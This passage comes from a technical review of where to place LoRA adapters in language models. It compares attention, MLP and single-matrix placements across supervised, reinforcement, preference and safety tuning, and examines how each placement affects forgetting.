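| Attention (q, k, v) | 12.8M | 58.6 | 18.4M | 69.5 |
| All seven types | 40.4M | 62.4 | 69.7M | 73.9 |

With PLoP's placement, the smaller model solved about seven more problems than with MLP-only and the larger model about five more, differences well within sampling error. The saving in parameters is more useful. In the 1.7B model, a smaller version of PLoP's choice (down, output and value) scored 75.2% with 27.5 million trainable parameters, as good as MLP-only with 44.0 million.

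The attention baseline came last by a wide margin, even with its own learning-rate sweep. But it leaves out the output matrix, which PLoP selected in the 1.7B model, and it has the fewest parameters in the table. This makes it a weaker test of attention than adapting all four projections.

The reversed choice did surprisingly well in the 1.7B model, scoring only 0.6 points below a PLoP adapter of the same size. It scored 5.1 points above the attention baseline, which differs only in using the value matrix instead of the gate matrix. Some of that gain may come from having 1.5 times as many parameters. Even so, including at least one MLP matrix seems to have mattered more in this model than following the ranking.

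PLoP's ranking did better in reinforcement learning. Hayou and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, which rewards each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. PLoP's choice reached 74.5% on GSM8K and the reversed choice reached 71.4%, both with 6.9 million trainable parameters. Adapting only the MLP layers reached 73.6% with 11.0 million, and adapting only query, key and value reached 72.1% with 7.2 million. The main text describes no separate learning-rate sweep for these runs.

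Hayou and colleagues also compared placements of equal size on ANLI, a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another. PLoP clearly did best in Qwen2.5-0.5B. In Llama-3.2-1B it did about as well as MLP-only, and attention-only did much worse than either. When they used PLoP's scores to choose layers rather than types of matrix, the results were inconsistent.

### DomLoRA: a single adapter

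PLoP still puts adapters in every layer. Work on safety tuning has narrowed the choice to one type of matrix, the up projection. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* goes further with DomLoRA, which adapts a single matrix in the entire model.

To find it, DomLoRA ranks the candidates by the expected squared size of the first gradient that would reach an adapter on each:

$$\text{PAGE} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 \frac{r}{3\,d_{in}}\, S,$$

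where $S$ is the average squared gradient of the frozen matrix over a small sample of the training data. The factor $1/(3d_{in})$ counts against the down matrix because of its wide input, but a down matrix still came first in both models tested.

Qwen3-8B has 252 candidate matrices. On one instruction dataset, the down matrix in layer 6 (the seventh block, since numbering starts at zero) accounted for 15% to 18% of the total across all of them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the down matrix in layer 1 ranked first. Each model had the same top-ranked matrix on four datasets covering instructions, conversation, mathematics and code, and the ranking was already present before any fine-tuning.

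In both pretrained models, the winning matrix has a very large input and is in an early layer, which helps explain the peak. A single input channel carries more than 90% of the squared size of the matrix's input, and a very large input produces a very large gradient. The gradient also grows with the error signal at the matrix's output, which is much stronger in early layers. In Llama, that signal falls by a factor of 940 from the first layer to the last. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* doesn't explain why the peak is in layer 6 of one model and layer 1 of the other.

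Each model then trained on 100,000 examples from Tulu3. The comparison used rank 64 throughout and three random seeds for the two placements in this table:

| Model and placement | Trainable parameters | Average of six tests (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before tuning | none | 67.7 | 63.8 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, all-linear | 174.6M | 67.4 | 53.2 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, DomLoRA | 1.0M | 68.6 | 57.4 | 92.6 |
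| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before tuning | none | 61.0 | 50.4 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all-linear | 167.8M | 58.2 | 41.2 | 77.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DomLoRA | 1.2M | 61.8 | 55.9 | 84.9 |

DomLoRA had the higher average with every seed. It also did better than PLoP's choice of the value, output and up projections, which averaged 65.3% on Qwen and 57.9% on Llama, both below all-linear placement.

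All-linear tuning made both models worse, and DomLoRA improved them by less than a point. Both models had already been extensively instruction-tuned, so they may have had little to learn from another 100,000 examples. Much of DomLoRA's advantage over all-linear tuning came from preserving existing abilities. On Llama, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, accounts for about 2.5 points of the 3.6-point gap between the two methods' average scores.

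The separate code and mathematics runs are better evidence that one adapter, on a single down matrix, can learn enough for gains of the size seen here. After training on programming problems, Llama's HumanEval score rose from 56.7% to 65.9% with both all-linear adapters and DomLoRA. After mathematics training, its score on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, rose from 43.2% to 48.4% with all-linear adapters and to 48.2% with DomLoRA.

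The gains don't show that the chosen *layer* matters. In its ablation, *Rethinking Adapter Placement* compared the winning down matrix with four other single matrices in Llama, and average scores fell as PAGE fell. But the other four were all value or output matrices, so the ablation didn't compare down matrices from different layers, and at rank 64 their adapters were less than half the size of the winner's. The comparison also didn't include an all-linear adapter at rank 1, which has 2.6 million parameters in this model and would have shown whether a small adapter spread over every layer does as well as one on a single matrix.

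In the same ablation, attention-only adapters averaged 60.2% across seven tests and MLP-only adapters 60.1%. The original model's scores on those tests average 60.0%, so neither placement produced much of an overall gain to compare.

### Did the losing placements get a fair learning rate?

The DomLoRA comparison used a default peak learning rate of 0.00002 for every placement, which is low for LoRA. The PLoP sweep started at five times that rate, and the hybrid study used ten times that rate. A shared rate is especially hard to justify when one adapter changes a single matrix and the other changes all 252.

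A low learning rate doesn't by itself explain why all-linear adapters did worse, since they changed Llama enough to lower its TruthfulQA score by nine points. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* also tested LoRA+, which gave $B$ a learning rate eight times that of $A$. With LoRA+, DomLoRA's average on the mathematics, code and conversation tests rose from 64.2% to 65.8%, while all-linear placement stayed at about 62.5%. But this is only one alternative setting, and a full sweep would also have tried lower rates.

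*Is Attention Enough?*, which found a near-tie between attention-only and all-linear adapters on Qwen3-8B, tuned the learning rate for each placement. In its short tuning runs on 512 examples, at the rate later used for both placements, the all-linear adapter had the lower validation loss, 0.356 against 0.363. By the end of the first full pass through the data, the two were level. This is consistent with attention adapters learning more slowly but catching up when the task is easy enough.

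### Why these exceptions might occur

Architecture is the obvious explanation for the hybrid results, but the models' small size and the use of only 2,000 training examples could also explain them. Training an ordinary transformer of the same size on the same examples would show whether the recurrent layers contributed.

A large adapter has less of an advantage when the training set is very small. The hybrid study truncated examples to 1,024 tokens, so a full set of 2,000 examples contained at most about 2 million tokens. At roughly 1 bit per token and 2 bits per parameter, even Qwen's 1.08-million-parameter attention adapter could store all of that information. Extra MLP parameters could still have made training faster.

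Easy or familiar tasks probably explain more of the cases where attention-only or narrower placements do as well. Qwen3-8B was already good at GSM8K before its training in *Is Attention Enough?*, and the models in the DomLoRA experiments were already good at following instructions. Hu and colleagues' early success with query and value adapters also came from narrow tasks. When a model needs only a small change, several placements can provide it, and the one that disturbs the model least may score best.

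Where a narrow placement beat a broad one at a shared learning rate, as in the hybrid and DomLoRA studies, poor tuning of the broad baseline may explain the result. With separate sweeps, attention-only placement tied on Qwen3-8B and lost clearly on the two smaller Qwen3 models. The attention adapters in those losses covered only the query, key and value matrices. Repeating the comparison with the output matrix included, and with the attention adapter the same size as the MLP adapter, would take little compute and show how much of the gap remains.

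## Does the answer change for preference tuning, safety tuning and reinforcement learning?

Most placement experiments use supervised training, and there is much less evidence for other kinds. For reinforcement learning with checkable answers, there are two direct comparisons of attention and MLP adapters, both on mathematics. For safety tuning, one study compares target modules but does not test attention-only adapters. For DPO and RLHF, there seems to be no published comparison.

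Preference tuning, safety tuning and reinforcement learning use losses that measure different things, although people often group the methods together as "alignment" or "post-training". In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a program marks the model's own attempts right or wrong. DPO compares two responses that a person or another model has already ranked. Safety tuning is named for its goal and can use any loss. The study of its target modules used ordinary supervised training.

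### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

In its reinforcement learning experiments, Thinking Machines trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to increase

$$\sum_t \frac{p_{\text{learner}}(t)}{p_{\text{sampler}}(t)}\,A,$$

where the sum covers the tokens of one attempt and $A$ is the attempt's reward minus the average reward for that problem. The ratio corrects for differences between the copy of the model that wrote the attempt and the copy in training.

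LoRA with adapters on every layer reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning on GSM8K and MATH, even at rank 1, though the noise of reinforcement learning could hide a small difference. On DeepMath, a larger and harder set of problems, Qwen3-8B-Base also learned at almost the same pace with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, regardless of rank.

On MATH, attention-only LoRA still did worse than MLP-only LoRA, and adapting both did about as well as adapting the MLP alone. The company's supervised experiments produced the same ranking.

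The rank-1 result makes adapter size an unlikely cause of the gap. In this model, an attention-only adapter at rank 4 is larger than an all-linear one at rank 1. Unless the placement runs used a very low rank, their attention-only adapter had more parameters than the rank-1 adapter that matched full fine-tuning. But the post gives only a plot of final reward against learning rate, without the rank or the size of the gap, so it is hard to say how much accuracy a user would lose.

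In GRPO runs by Hayou and colleagues, MLP-only adapters scored 1.5 points higher on GSM8K than query, key and value adapters. The standard error was about 1.7 points, so the difference could easily be chance, and the attention adapter was also a third smaller. The result is in the same direction as the MATH experiment's but adds little evidence.

However, in the reinforcement learning experiments that updated half of the attention heads directly, without LoRA, freezing every MLP often did not reduce performance.

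### A dozen methods with the same target modules

*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of adapter methods for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but it doesn't compare target modules. The researchers tested more than 12 methods on mathematics. They put adapters on all seven types of matrix, citing the Thinking Machines result. Their ablations covered the loss, learning rate, rank and batch size.

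They conclude that standard LoRA is "suboptimal" for reinforcement learning. Their smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned to reason from the outputs of a stronger model. It trained on about 17,400 problems, with eight attempts at each and rank-32 adapters. The best method was DoRA, which trains the length and direction of the weights separately. The published averages, however, don't equal the plain means of the six benchmark accuracies listed with them:

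| Method | Published average (%) | Mean of the six accuracies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| LoRA | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| DoRA | 46.6 | 40.6 |

The trained methods rank the same either way, but going by the plain means, LoRA didn't improve the model at all. Full fine-tuning improved it by only about two points, so we can learn little from comparing adapters here.

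Every method also used a learning rate of 0.00001. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning, in both supervised training and reinforcement learning. If the same holds here, LoRA and full fine-tuning can't both have run at their best rates. LoRA+, which differs from ordinary LoRA only in its learning rates, scored 1.4 points higher on average in the published results, so some of LoRA's shortfall may come from the choice of learning rate.

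Yin and colleagues also found that rank 1 severely limited reasoning, whereas Thinking Machines found it sufficient. A rank-1 adapter on this model could in principle hold all the information in the rewards, so a count of bits doesn't explain the disagreement. The starting models probably matter more, because a base model can gain a lot from learning to use abilities it already has, while a model that already writes long solutions may need a more complicated change. Thinking Machines also swept the learning rate for each rank.

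If rank 1 is sometimes too small, comparing placements at that rank could be misleading. An attention-only adapter might perform worse than an all-linear one at rank 1 because it has a third as many parameters, even if it would perform about as well at rank 32.

### Which adapter entries learn from rewards?

*Not How Many, But Which* examines placement at the level of individual entries of $B$. Besides its toy network, it tests real language models with adapters on all linear layers, where $A$ is random and frozen and only a small number of entries of $B$ are trained. These are either random entries or the ones with the largest average gradient over a sample of training examples.

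In supervised training on Alpaca, the choice hardly mattered. Qwen2.5-1.5B's average on seven tests rose from 53.0% to 61.6% with 50,000 random entries and 61.9% with 50,000 chosen ones, against 62.4% with full LoRA. Under GRPO, random entries often learned almost nothing:

| Model and test | Before (%) | Random entries (%) | Chosen entries (%) | Full LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 9.5 | 9.8 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
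| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 79.3 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 82.9 | 83.4 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 50.4 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 56.6 |

The 1.5B runs trained 10,000 entries, about 0.05% of the adapter.

The explanation is how much the gradients change direction from step to step. *Not How Many, But Which* measured the cosine similarity between gradients at different steps on MATH, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Across three sizes of Qwen2.5, the similarity was 0.61 to 0.85 in supervised training and −0.03 to 0.04 under GRPO. Supervised training pushes almost any set of entries in a consistent direction, so training that set makes progress, while under GRPO most entries move back and forth and only a few keep moving the same way.

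Those few are mostly in the value, output and down matrices, in both Qwen and Llama models. PLoP selected the same three for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on mathematics text. Value and output belong to attention and down belongs to the MLP, so the reward signal isn't confined to the MLP, and a user who adapts only one of the two layer types leaves out at least one of these matrices.

This does not establish a ranking of modules, though. The method compares raw gradients across matrices whose inputs differ in scale, and a large input alone can produce a large gradient. Adam largely removes such differences, so a matrix with small but consistent gradients could learn just as well. The random entries were also spread over every type of matrix, whereas a test of module type would have compared, say, 10,000 chosen entries from attention with 10,000 from the MLP.

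Gradients are a less reliable guide for setting the rank of whole layers. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) put adapters on all seven projections of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, varied the rank by layer, and reported that this kind of adaptive allocation fails under GRPO. It kept $\alpha$ at twice the rank in every layer, so the multiplier $\alpha/r$ was constant and can't explain the failure. But it used one random seed and 200 test problems, enough to detect only large differences.

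### Safety tuning on refusals

Safety training can damage a model's reasoning, an effect researchers call the safety tax. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) looked for adapters that avoid it. They trained three reasoning models on DirectRefusal, a dataset of harmful requests paired with refusals. They used the ordinary supervised loss, with no ranked pairs and no reward, so their method was instruction tuning on a very narrow set of responses.

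They compared target modules on the largest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, at rank 1. They trained each adapter for ten epochs and tested the model after every epoch. To measure safety, they had another model judge the answers to 310 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. To measure reasoning, they used competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and two sets of programming problems. They then plotted each checkpoint's reasoning score against its safety score and compared the Pareto frontiers, meaning the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both scores.

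MLP-only adapters gave about the same frontier as adapters on both attention and the MLP, although the combined adapter was larger. Attention adapters were therefore unnecessary once the MLP had them, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test attention-only adapters, which might have worked just as well. They focused on the MLP because they regard it as the part of the model that transforms features, and they left attention to future work.

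Within the MLP, the up projection was the best single matrix to adapt. Adapting it alone often matched adapting all three matrices and did better on both programming benchmarks, while adapting only the down projection was noticeably worse. The three adapters are the same size, so size can't explain this ranking. Up-projection adapters on 16 middle layers did better than adapters on 16 earlier or later layers, and on AIME and GPQA they did as well as adapters on all 48 layers.

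The advantage of up over down is surprising given why Xue and Mirzasoleiman expected rank 1 to work. They cite earlier research in which a single direction in the model's internal vectors controlled refusal. A rank-1 adapter on the down matrix seems ideal for writing such a direction. If $h$ is the input to that matrix, the adapter adds

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\,b\,(a \cdot h)$$

to the layer's output, which always lies along the single vector $b$. A rank-1 adapter on the up matrix adds

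$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\,(a \cdot x)\;W_{\text{down}}\left[\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot b\right]$$

instead, where $x$ is the input to the MLP. The direction of this change depends on which units the frozen gate has switched on. That may help the adapter change responses to harmful requests without disturbing mathematics, but this is a guess, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman leave the reason open.

The ranking may also be specific to this task. DomLoRA chose a down matrix in both its models, and the entries that *Not How Many, But Which* selected for GRPO were often in down matrices too. Neither looked for the placement that best preserves reasoning while adding refusals.

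The ablation is limited evidence even for safety tuning. It covers one model, and AIME has only 30 problems, each attempted eight times. A Pareto frontier consists of the best of ten checkpoints, judged by the test scores themselves, so checkpoints can end up on it by luck. None of the benchmarks measures whether the model now refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is an obvious risk when every training response is a refusal.

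LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning disappeared when Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with no special reasoning training. They attribute this to the type of skill being preserved. In their theory, a low-rank update disturbs an existing ability less if that ability depends on many directions in the weights, as they think reasoning does. But this model was also about a ninth the size of the 14B one, which could explain the result instead. The theory describes a linear model with one weight matrix, so it can't predict which modules LoRA should target.

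### Why DPO could favour different modules

DPO's loss depends on the difference between two responses. Let $m$ be the quantity inside the logistic function in the loss, the margin by which the preferred response has gained on the rejected one. The gradient is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\right].$$

The bracket subtracts the gradient for the rejected response from the gradient for the preferred one, so whatever the two gradients have in common cancels. If both responses are in French and explain the same fact, a change that makes French or that fact more likely in both does little to reduce the loss.

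DPO changes how the kernel argument applies to MLP adapters. In supervised training, a module contributes a lot if its gradients are large and similar across tokens. In DPO, its contribution depends on how its gradients differ between the preferred and rejected responses. The MLP has most of the weights, so its gradients may be large in total, but much of that could cancel between the two responses. The same could happen in attention. Parameter counts don't show which module can contribute more, but measuring the gradient difference in each before training would.

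When LoRA training starts, the model matches the reference, so $m$ is zero and $\sigma(-m)$ is one half. As the model comes to favor the preferred response more strongly than the reference does, $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks and the pair has less influence on training. DPO therefore tends to need a limited change from the starting model, and a good placement would produce the required margin while changing as little else as possible. A high-capacity placement could be a disadvantage if it also changed behavior unrelated to the preferences.

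These are reasons why the best placement might differ, and they don't predict which one would win.

### Depth in place of module type

The most careful DPO placement study, *Hierarchical Alignment* (Chen, Dong and Zhang, 2025), varies which layers get adapters but not the module type. It trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In every run, it put adapters on the query, key, value and output projections and froze all the MLPs.

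They compared three ways of distributing the adapters. The first used rank 16 on the middle third of the layers. Another spread the same number of parameters over all the layers, at rank 5 or 6. The third used rank 16 on every layer, with about three times as many parameters. These are the averages over three random seeds on held-out pairs:

| Model and adapted layers | Trainable parameters | DPO loss | Pairs ranked correctly (%) | Drift from reference |
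|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle | 3.2M | 0.677 | 58.2 | 0.006 |
| Qwen, all layers, same size | 3.2M | 0.686 | 56.1 | 0.003 |
| Qwen, all layers, rank 16 | 10.1M | 0.674 | 59.4 | 0.009 |
| Llama, middle | 4.7M | 0.663 | 59.4 | 0.020 |
| Llama, all layers, same size | 4.7M | 0.668 | 58.9 | 0.020 |
| Llama, all layers, rank 16 | 13.6M | 0.655 | 59.6 | 0.060 |

Drift is how far the model's predictions have moved from the reference, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence on the tokens of the preferred responses.

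At equal size, adapters in the middle layers gave a lower loss than spread-out adapters in both models, and the 95% confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero. The differences are small partly because the loss starts at only 0.693. On Qwen, the middle adapters reduced it by 0.016 and the spread-out adapters by 0.008.

Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to twice the rank, which makes a high-rank adapter change its layer faster at the start of training. The comparison between the middle and spread-out adapters is still fair, because $\alpha$ summed over the layers is the same for both. The sum is about three times as high for the large all-layer adapter, so that adapter learned faster as well as having more parameters. A higher learning rate might have brought the middle adapters closer to it.

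None of these adapters moved the model far from its starting point. After one pass at a shared learning rate of 0.00001, all six placements in the table ranked fewer than 60% of the held-out pairs correctly, when guessing would give 50%. The losses may therefore mostly reflect which layers learn fastest.

A finer search over overlapping groups of layers gives some evidence that placements differ in how much drift they need. On Qwen, layers 13 to 21 reached a slightly lower loss than layers 10 to 18 (0.675 against 0.677) with about a third less drift, at the same size and learning rate. Llama did best with layers 6 to 16. The best group varied, but in both models the loss was higher at either end of the network.

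### Lower loss, but not clearly better answers

Chen and colleagues then asked two language models, DeepSeek-v4-pro and GPT-5.5, to choose between two answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Each pair appeared in both orders, and if a model's choice changed with the order, the result counted as a tie. The scores are the share of prompts won minus the share lost.

On Qwen, both judges preferred the middle-layer adapter to the spread-out adapter of the same size, by 8.1 and 4.9 points, though the second result could be chance. On Llama, they preferred the spread-out adapter, by 7.6 and 8.3 points, even though it had the higher held-out loss. Choosing the Llama placement by held-out loss would therefore have produced answers that these judges liked less.

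The adapter on the selected middle layers matched the larger all-layer adapter on Qwen, within the uncertainty, but trailed it by 6.1 and 7.7 points on Llama. The paper's three authors also served as annotators, judging answers without knowing which adapter had produced them. They leaned towards the all-layer adapter on both models, but with 120 prompts per model neither result was conclusive. They read the answers in Chinese translation, which may have hidden differences in style.

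All the answers came from one training seed, so the judges' verdicts don't show how much results vary between runs. Llama's answers were also weak. Whatever the placement, it won less than 5% of comparisons in AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark for open-ended answers, after a correction for length. In an earlier experiment with Qwen3-8B, DPO lowered the loss, but judges couldn't reliably tell the tuned model's answers from the original's, so comparing placements on that model would not have been informative.

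This disagreement between loss and judgement also matters for instruction tuning, where the Thinking Machines comparison of placements relies on loss. It shows that a placement with lower loss can produce answers that people or judges like no more, or even less. It doesn't directly undermine the Thinking Machines result, since the DPO differences were small and DPO uses a different loss.

### Attention against the MLP in DPO and RLHF

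As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to compare attention-only with MLP-only adapters under DPO, in reward models, or in RLHF with a learned reward while controlling for size and learning rate. Researchers have used different placements for these tasks without comparing them. *OI-Bench* (2026), which tests whether misleading instructions added to multiple-choice options sway a model, ran DPO with rank-64 adapters on all seven projections. Chen and colleagues adapted only attention. The two differ in so many other ways that comparing their results would not show the effect of placement.

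Older RLHF work mostly followed the original LoRA recipe of adapting only the attention weights. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) put adapters on every attention projection of the reward model. A reward model only scores responses, which may take a simpler change than learning to write them. Good results with attention adapters on a reward model therefore might not carry over to the model that writes the responses.

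The best evidence that attention adapters can be enough for RLHF comes from *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023). It adapted the query, key, value and output projections, training 16.7 million parameters with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT. The LoRA model won 48.2% of comparisons with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on the AlpacaFarm evaluation, while a fully fine-tuned model won 46.7%.

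The fully fine-tuned model was trained with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and the LoRA model was trained without one, so the two runs differed in more than the number of trainable weights. Win rate is also a coarse measure, and the gap is only 1.5 points. Still, the LoRA model matched full fine-tuning with every MLP frozen. MLP adapters might have done better, or reached the same win rate with fewer parameters.

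## How does placement affect what the model forgets?

A placement that learns more may also forget more. In the two hybrid models, attention-only adapters mostly forgot less than the others, but perhaps only because they had learned less. A study has to measure both learning and forgetting to find out whether attention is a safer place for an adapter.

### The learning–forgetting curve

Biderman and colleagues compare learning with forgetting by plotting each trained model's score on the new task against its average score on tests of older abilities. Models trained with the same configuration for different lengths of time form a curve. Longer training usually increases both learning and forgetting.

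A fair comparison of two placements measures how much each has forgotten at a level of learning that both can reach. Suppose an attention-only adapter gains 10 points on the new task and loses 1 elsewhere, while an MLP-only adapter gains 15 and loses 4. These figures don't show which placement has the better tradeoff between learning and forgetting. If the MLP-only adapter had lost only half a point when its gain reached 10, it would have the better tradeoff, even though its final model forgot more.

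There is a general reason why small changes cause little forgetting. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Take Only What You Need*, prove a limit on how much an update $\Delta W$ can raise the loss on old material:

$$F \le \lVert \nabla \ell \rVert\,\lVert \Delta W \rVert + \frac{L}{2}\,\lVert \Delta W \rVert^2.$$

$F$ is the rise in loss on the old material, $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of that loss before the update, and $L$ is an upper bound on how quickly that gradient can change. The size of a matrix, $\lVert\cdot\rVert$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Both terms shrink as the update shrinks, wherever the adapter is placed.

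The formula gives only the worst case. Two updates of the same size can do very different amounts of damage, depending on whether they point in directions the model's old abilities rely on. A placement therefore has an advantage only if it lets the adapter learn as much while doing less damage.

LoRA users can also reduce forgetting without changing the placement, either by stopping training earlier or by multiplying the finished $BA$ by a number between 0 and 1, which gives a model between the original and the tuned one. The lower forgetting of attention-only placement therefore matters little unless it also beats an MLP adapter that was stopped early or scaled down.

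### What rank does when every module has an adapter

The best-known results on forgetting under LoRA come from Biderman and colleagues, who trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. They used both instruction data and continued pretraining on raw text. Their measure of old abilities was the average of HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (school science). These are some of the averages after long training:

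| Training data | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) | LoRA rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, continued pretraining | 54.5 | 61.7 | 256 |
| Magicoder, instruction tuning | 41.4 | 50.9 | 64 |
| Mathematical web pages, continued pretraining | 61.3 | 61.6 | 256 |
| MetaMathQA, instruction tuning | 55.9 | 56.7 | 256 |

Random guessing would average about 33% on these tests, so full fine-tuning on Magicoder left the model only eight points above chance.

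The 9.5-point difference on Magicoder overstates LoRA's advantage, because rank-64 adapters also learned less code. At rank 256, a fairer comparison, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and still forgot less. In continued pretraining on code, LoRA needed about 20 billion tokens to reach the HumanEval score that full fine-tuning reached with 4 billion, but it had forgotten less at that point.

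LoRA's advantage disappeared in mathematics. In continued pretraining, the tradeoff curves for LoRA and full fine-tuning roughly overlapped until full fine-tuning reached higher GSM8K scores without additional forgetting. In instruction tuning, full fine-tuning had a slightly better curve. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer a better tradeoff for code and full fine-tuning a better one for mathematics.

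The training data probably explain part of this. The mathematical web pages caused the least forgetting of the four datasets, and most of their text is ordinary English, which is closer than Python to what HellaSwag and WinoGrande test. On the broader Tülu-v2 mix, forgetting was mild throughout. Full fine-tuning forgot less than LoRA after two epochs, but by the sixth it forgot the most, and higher LoRA ranks forgot more than lower ones.

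Low rank seems to limit forgetting more than other common methods of restraining the model. Biderman and colleagues tried weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and attention dropout, which randomly switches off some attention during training. On Magicoder, models trained with either method learned and forgot about as much as those trained with ordinary full fine-tuning. Models trained with rank-256 LoRA learned as much but forgot less.

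All these LoRA runs had adapters on all seven types of matrix, so they show the effect of rank, not placement. Biderman and colleagues separately compare attention, MLP and all-linear adapters, but report only HumanEval scores for them. Running the three older-ability tests on those models would have shown whether the MLP adapters, which scored higher on code, also caused more forgetting.

### Attention adapters in an image model

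Lu and colleagues measured both what a model learned and what it forgot as they varied adapter placement, although their main test used an image model, CLIP. It matches pictures with text through two stacks of transformer blocks, a vision encoder and a text encoder. The researchers trained LoRA adapters of different ranks, in different parts of each encoder, to recognize types of aircraft. They then used ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, to check how well the model could still classify other things.

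Models with attention-only adapters forgot less, but they also learned less about aircraft. The comparison didn't match the models on how much they learned, so they may have forgotten less simply because training changed them less. Higher ranks also improved learning and increased forgetting, and the rank with the best balance depended on both the module and the task.

A second experiment trained adapters on every matrix and then removed them one group at a time. Removing the MLP adapters reduced accuracy on aircraft only slightly and recovered some of the lost ability on ImageNet. At first sight, this suggests that the MLP adapters caused most of the forgetting and contributed little to accuracy on aircraft.

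However, removing the vision encoder's value adapters also had little effect on the aircraft task and restored a substantial part of the older ability. Value matrices are part of attention, so the harmful changes were not confined to the MLP. The test also removed adapters from a model whose adapters had all been trained together, so the remaining ones may already have learned most of what the removed ones had. An attention-only adapter trained from the start might differ considerably from the attention adapters left after such a removal.

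Lu and colleagues didn't take these results as a reason to use attention alone. Their own method, CoDyRA, puts adapters on every matrix and gives each rank-1 piece of an adapter its own weight:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} w_i\, b_i a_i^{\top}.$$

Training adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights $|w_i|$. A piece that doesn't help enough with the new task gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out, so each matrix has its own effective rank. The method aims to reduce forgetting by limiting the size of the update in each place instead of excluding one type of layer in advance.

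### More attention matrices, more forgetting

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, come closer to matching what different placements learn. They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on eight kinds of text in sequence, including medical abstracts, financial text and novels, with about 200,000 tokens of each. They applied LoRA either to the attention output matrix alone or to all four attention matrices.

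Their measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Learning is the average change on each domain just after training on it. Forgetting is the average change on the seven earlier domains at the end. Both are relative to the model before any fine-tuning:

| Adapted matrices | Rank | Learning rate | Parameters | Learning (%) | Earlier domains at the end (%) |
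|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o | 1 | 0.001 | 0.09M | −21.3 | +12.2 |
| o | 8 | 0.001 | 0.74M | −24.3 | +11.7 |
| o | 16 | 0.001 | 1.47M | −24.5 | +13.3 |
| o | 8 | 0.0003 | 0.74M | −21.5 | +14.0 |
| q, k, v, o | 8 | 0.001 | 2.21M | −23.8 | +21.6 |
| q, k, v, o | 16 | 0.001 | 4.42M | −21.4 | +27.4 |
| q, k, v, o | 8 | 0.0003 | 2.21M | −24.0 | +15.8 |

The positive numbers in the last column mean the model ended up worse on the earlier domains than if it had never trained on them.

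At rank 8 and the higher learning rate, adapting all four matrices instead of only the output matrix raised forgetting from 11.7% to 21.6%. Learning barely changed, from 24.3% to 23.8%, so extra learning doesn't explain the extra forgetting. Adapter size is also an unlikely explanation. Adapting all four matrices triples the number of parameters, but a sixteenfold increase in adapter size on the output matrix alone raised forgetting by only 1.1 points.

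The learning rate accounts for much of the gap in forgetting. With adapters on all four matrices, the model learned slightly more and forgot 5.8 points less at the lower rate, so the higher rate was probably too high for that placement. Adapters on the output matrix did better at the higher rate. With each placement at the better of its two rates, learning is almost equal and the gap in forgetting shrinks from 9.9 points to 4.1 (11.7% for the output matrix and 15.8% for all four).

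The remaining gap may also depend on the order of the domains, which was the same for both placements. With a rank-1 adapter on the output matrix, Yao and colleagues measured 12.2% forgetting in this order and 17.9% in another that began with medical text.

The experiment supports a narrow placement within attention. It included no LoRA adapters on the MLP, so it can't show whether adapting attention causes less forgetting than adapting the MLP. Every LoRA configuration tested damaged the earlier domains, which is evidence that restricting adapters to attention doesn't by itself prevent forgetting.

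### Attention against the MLP, with both scores

The most direct comparison of attention with the MLP comes from multimodal models, which answer questions about images. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained different parts of such models directly, without LoRA, and froze the rest.

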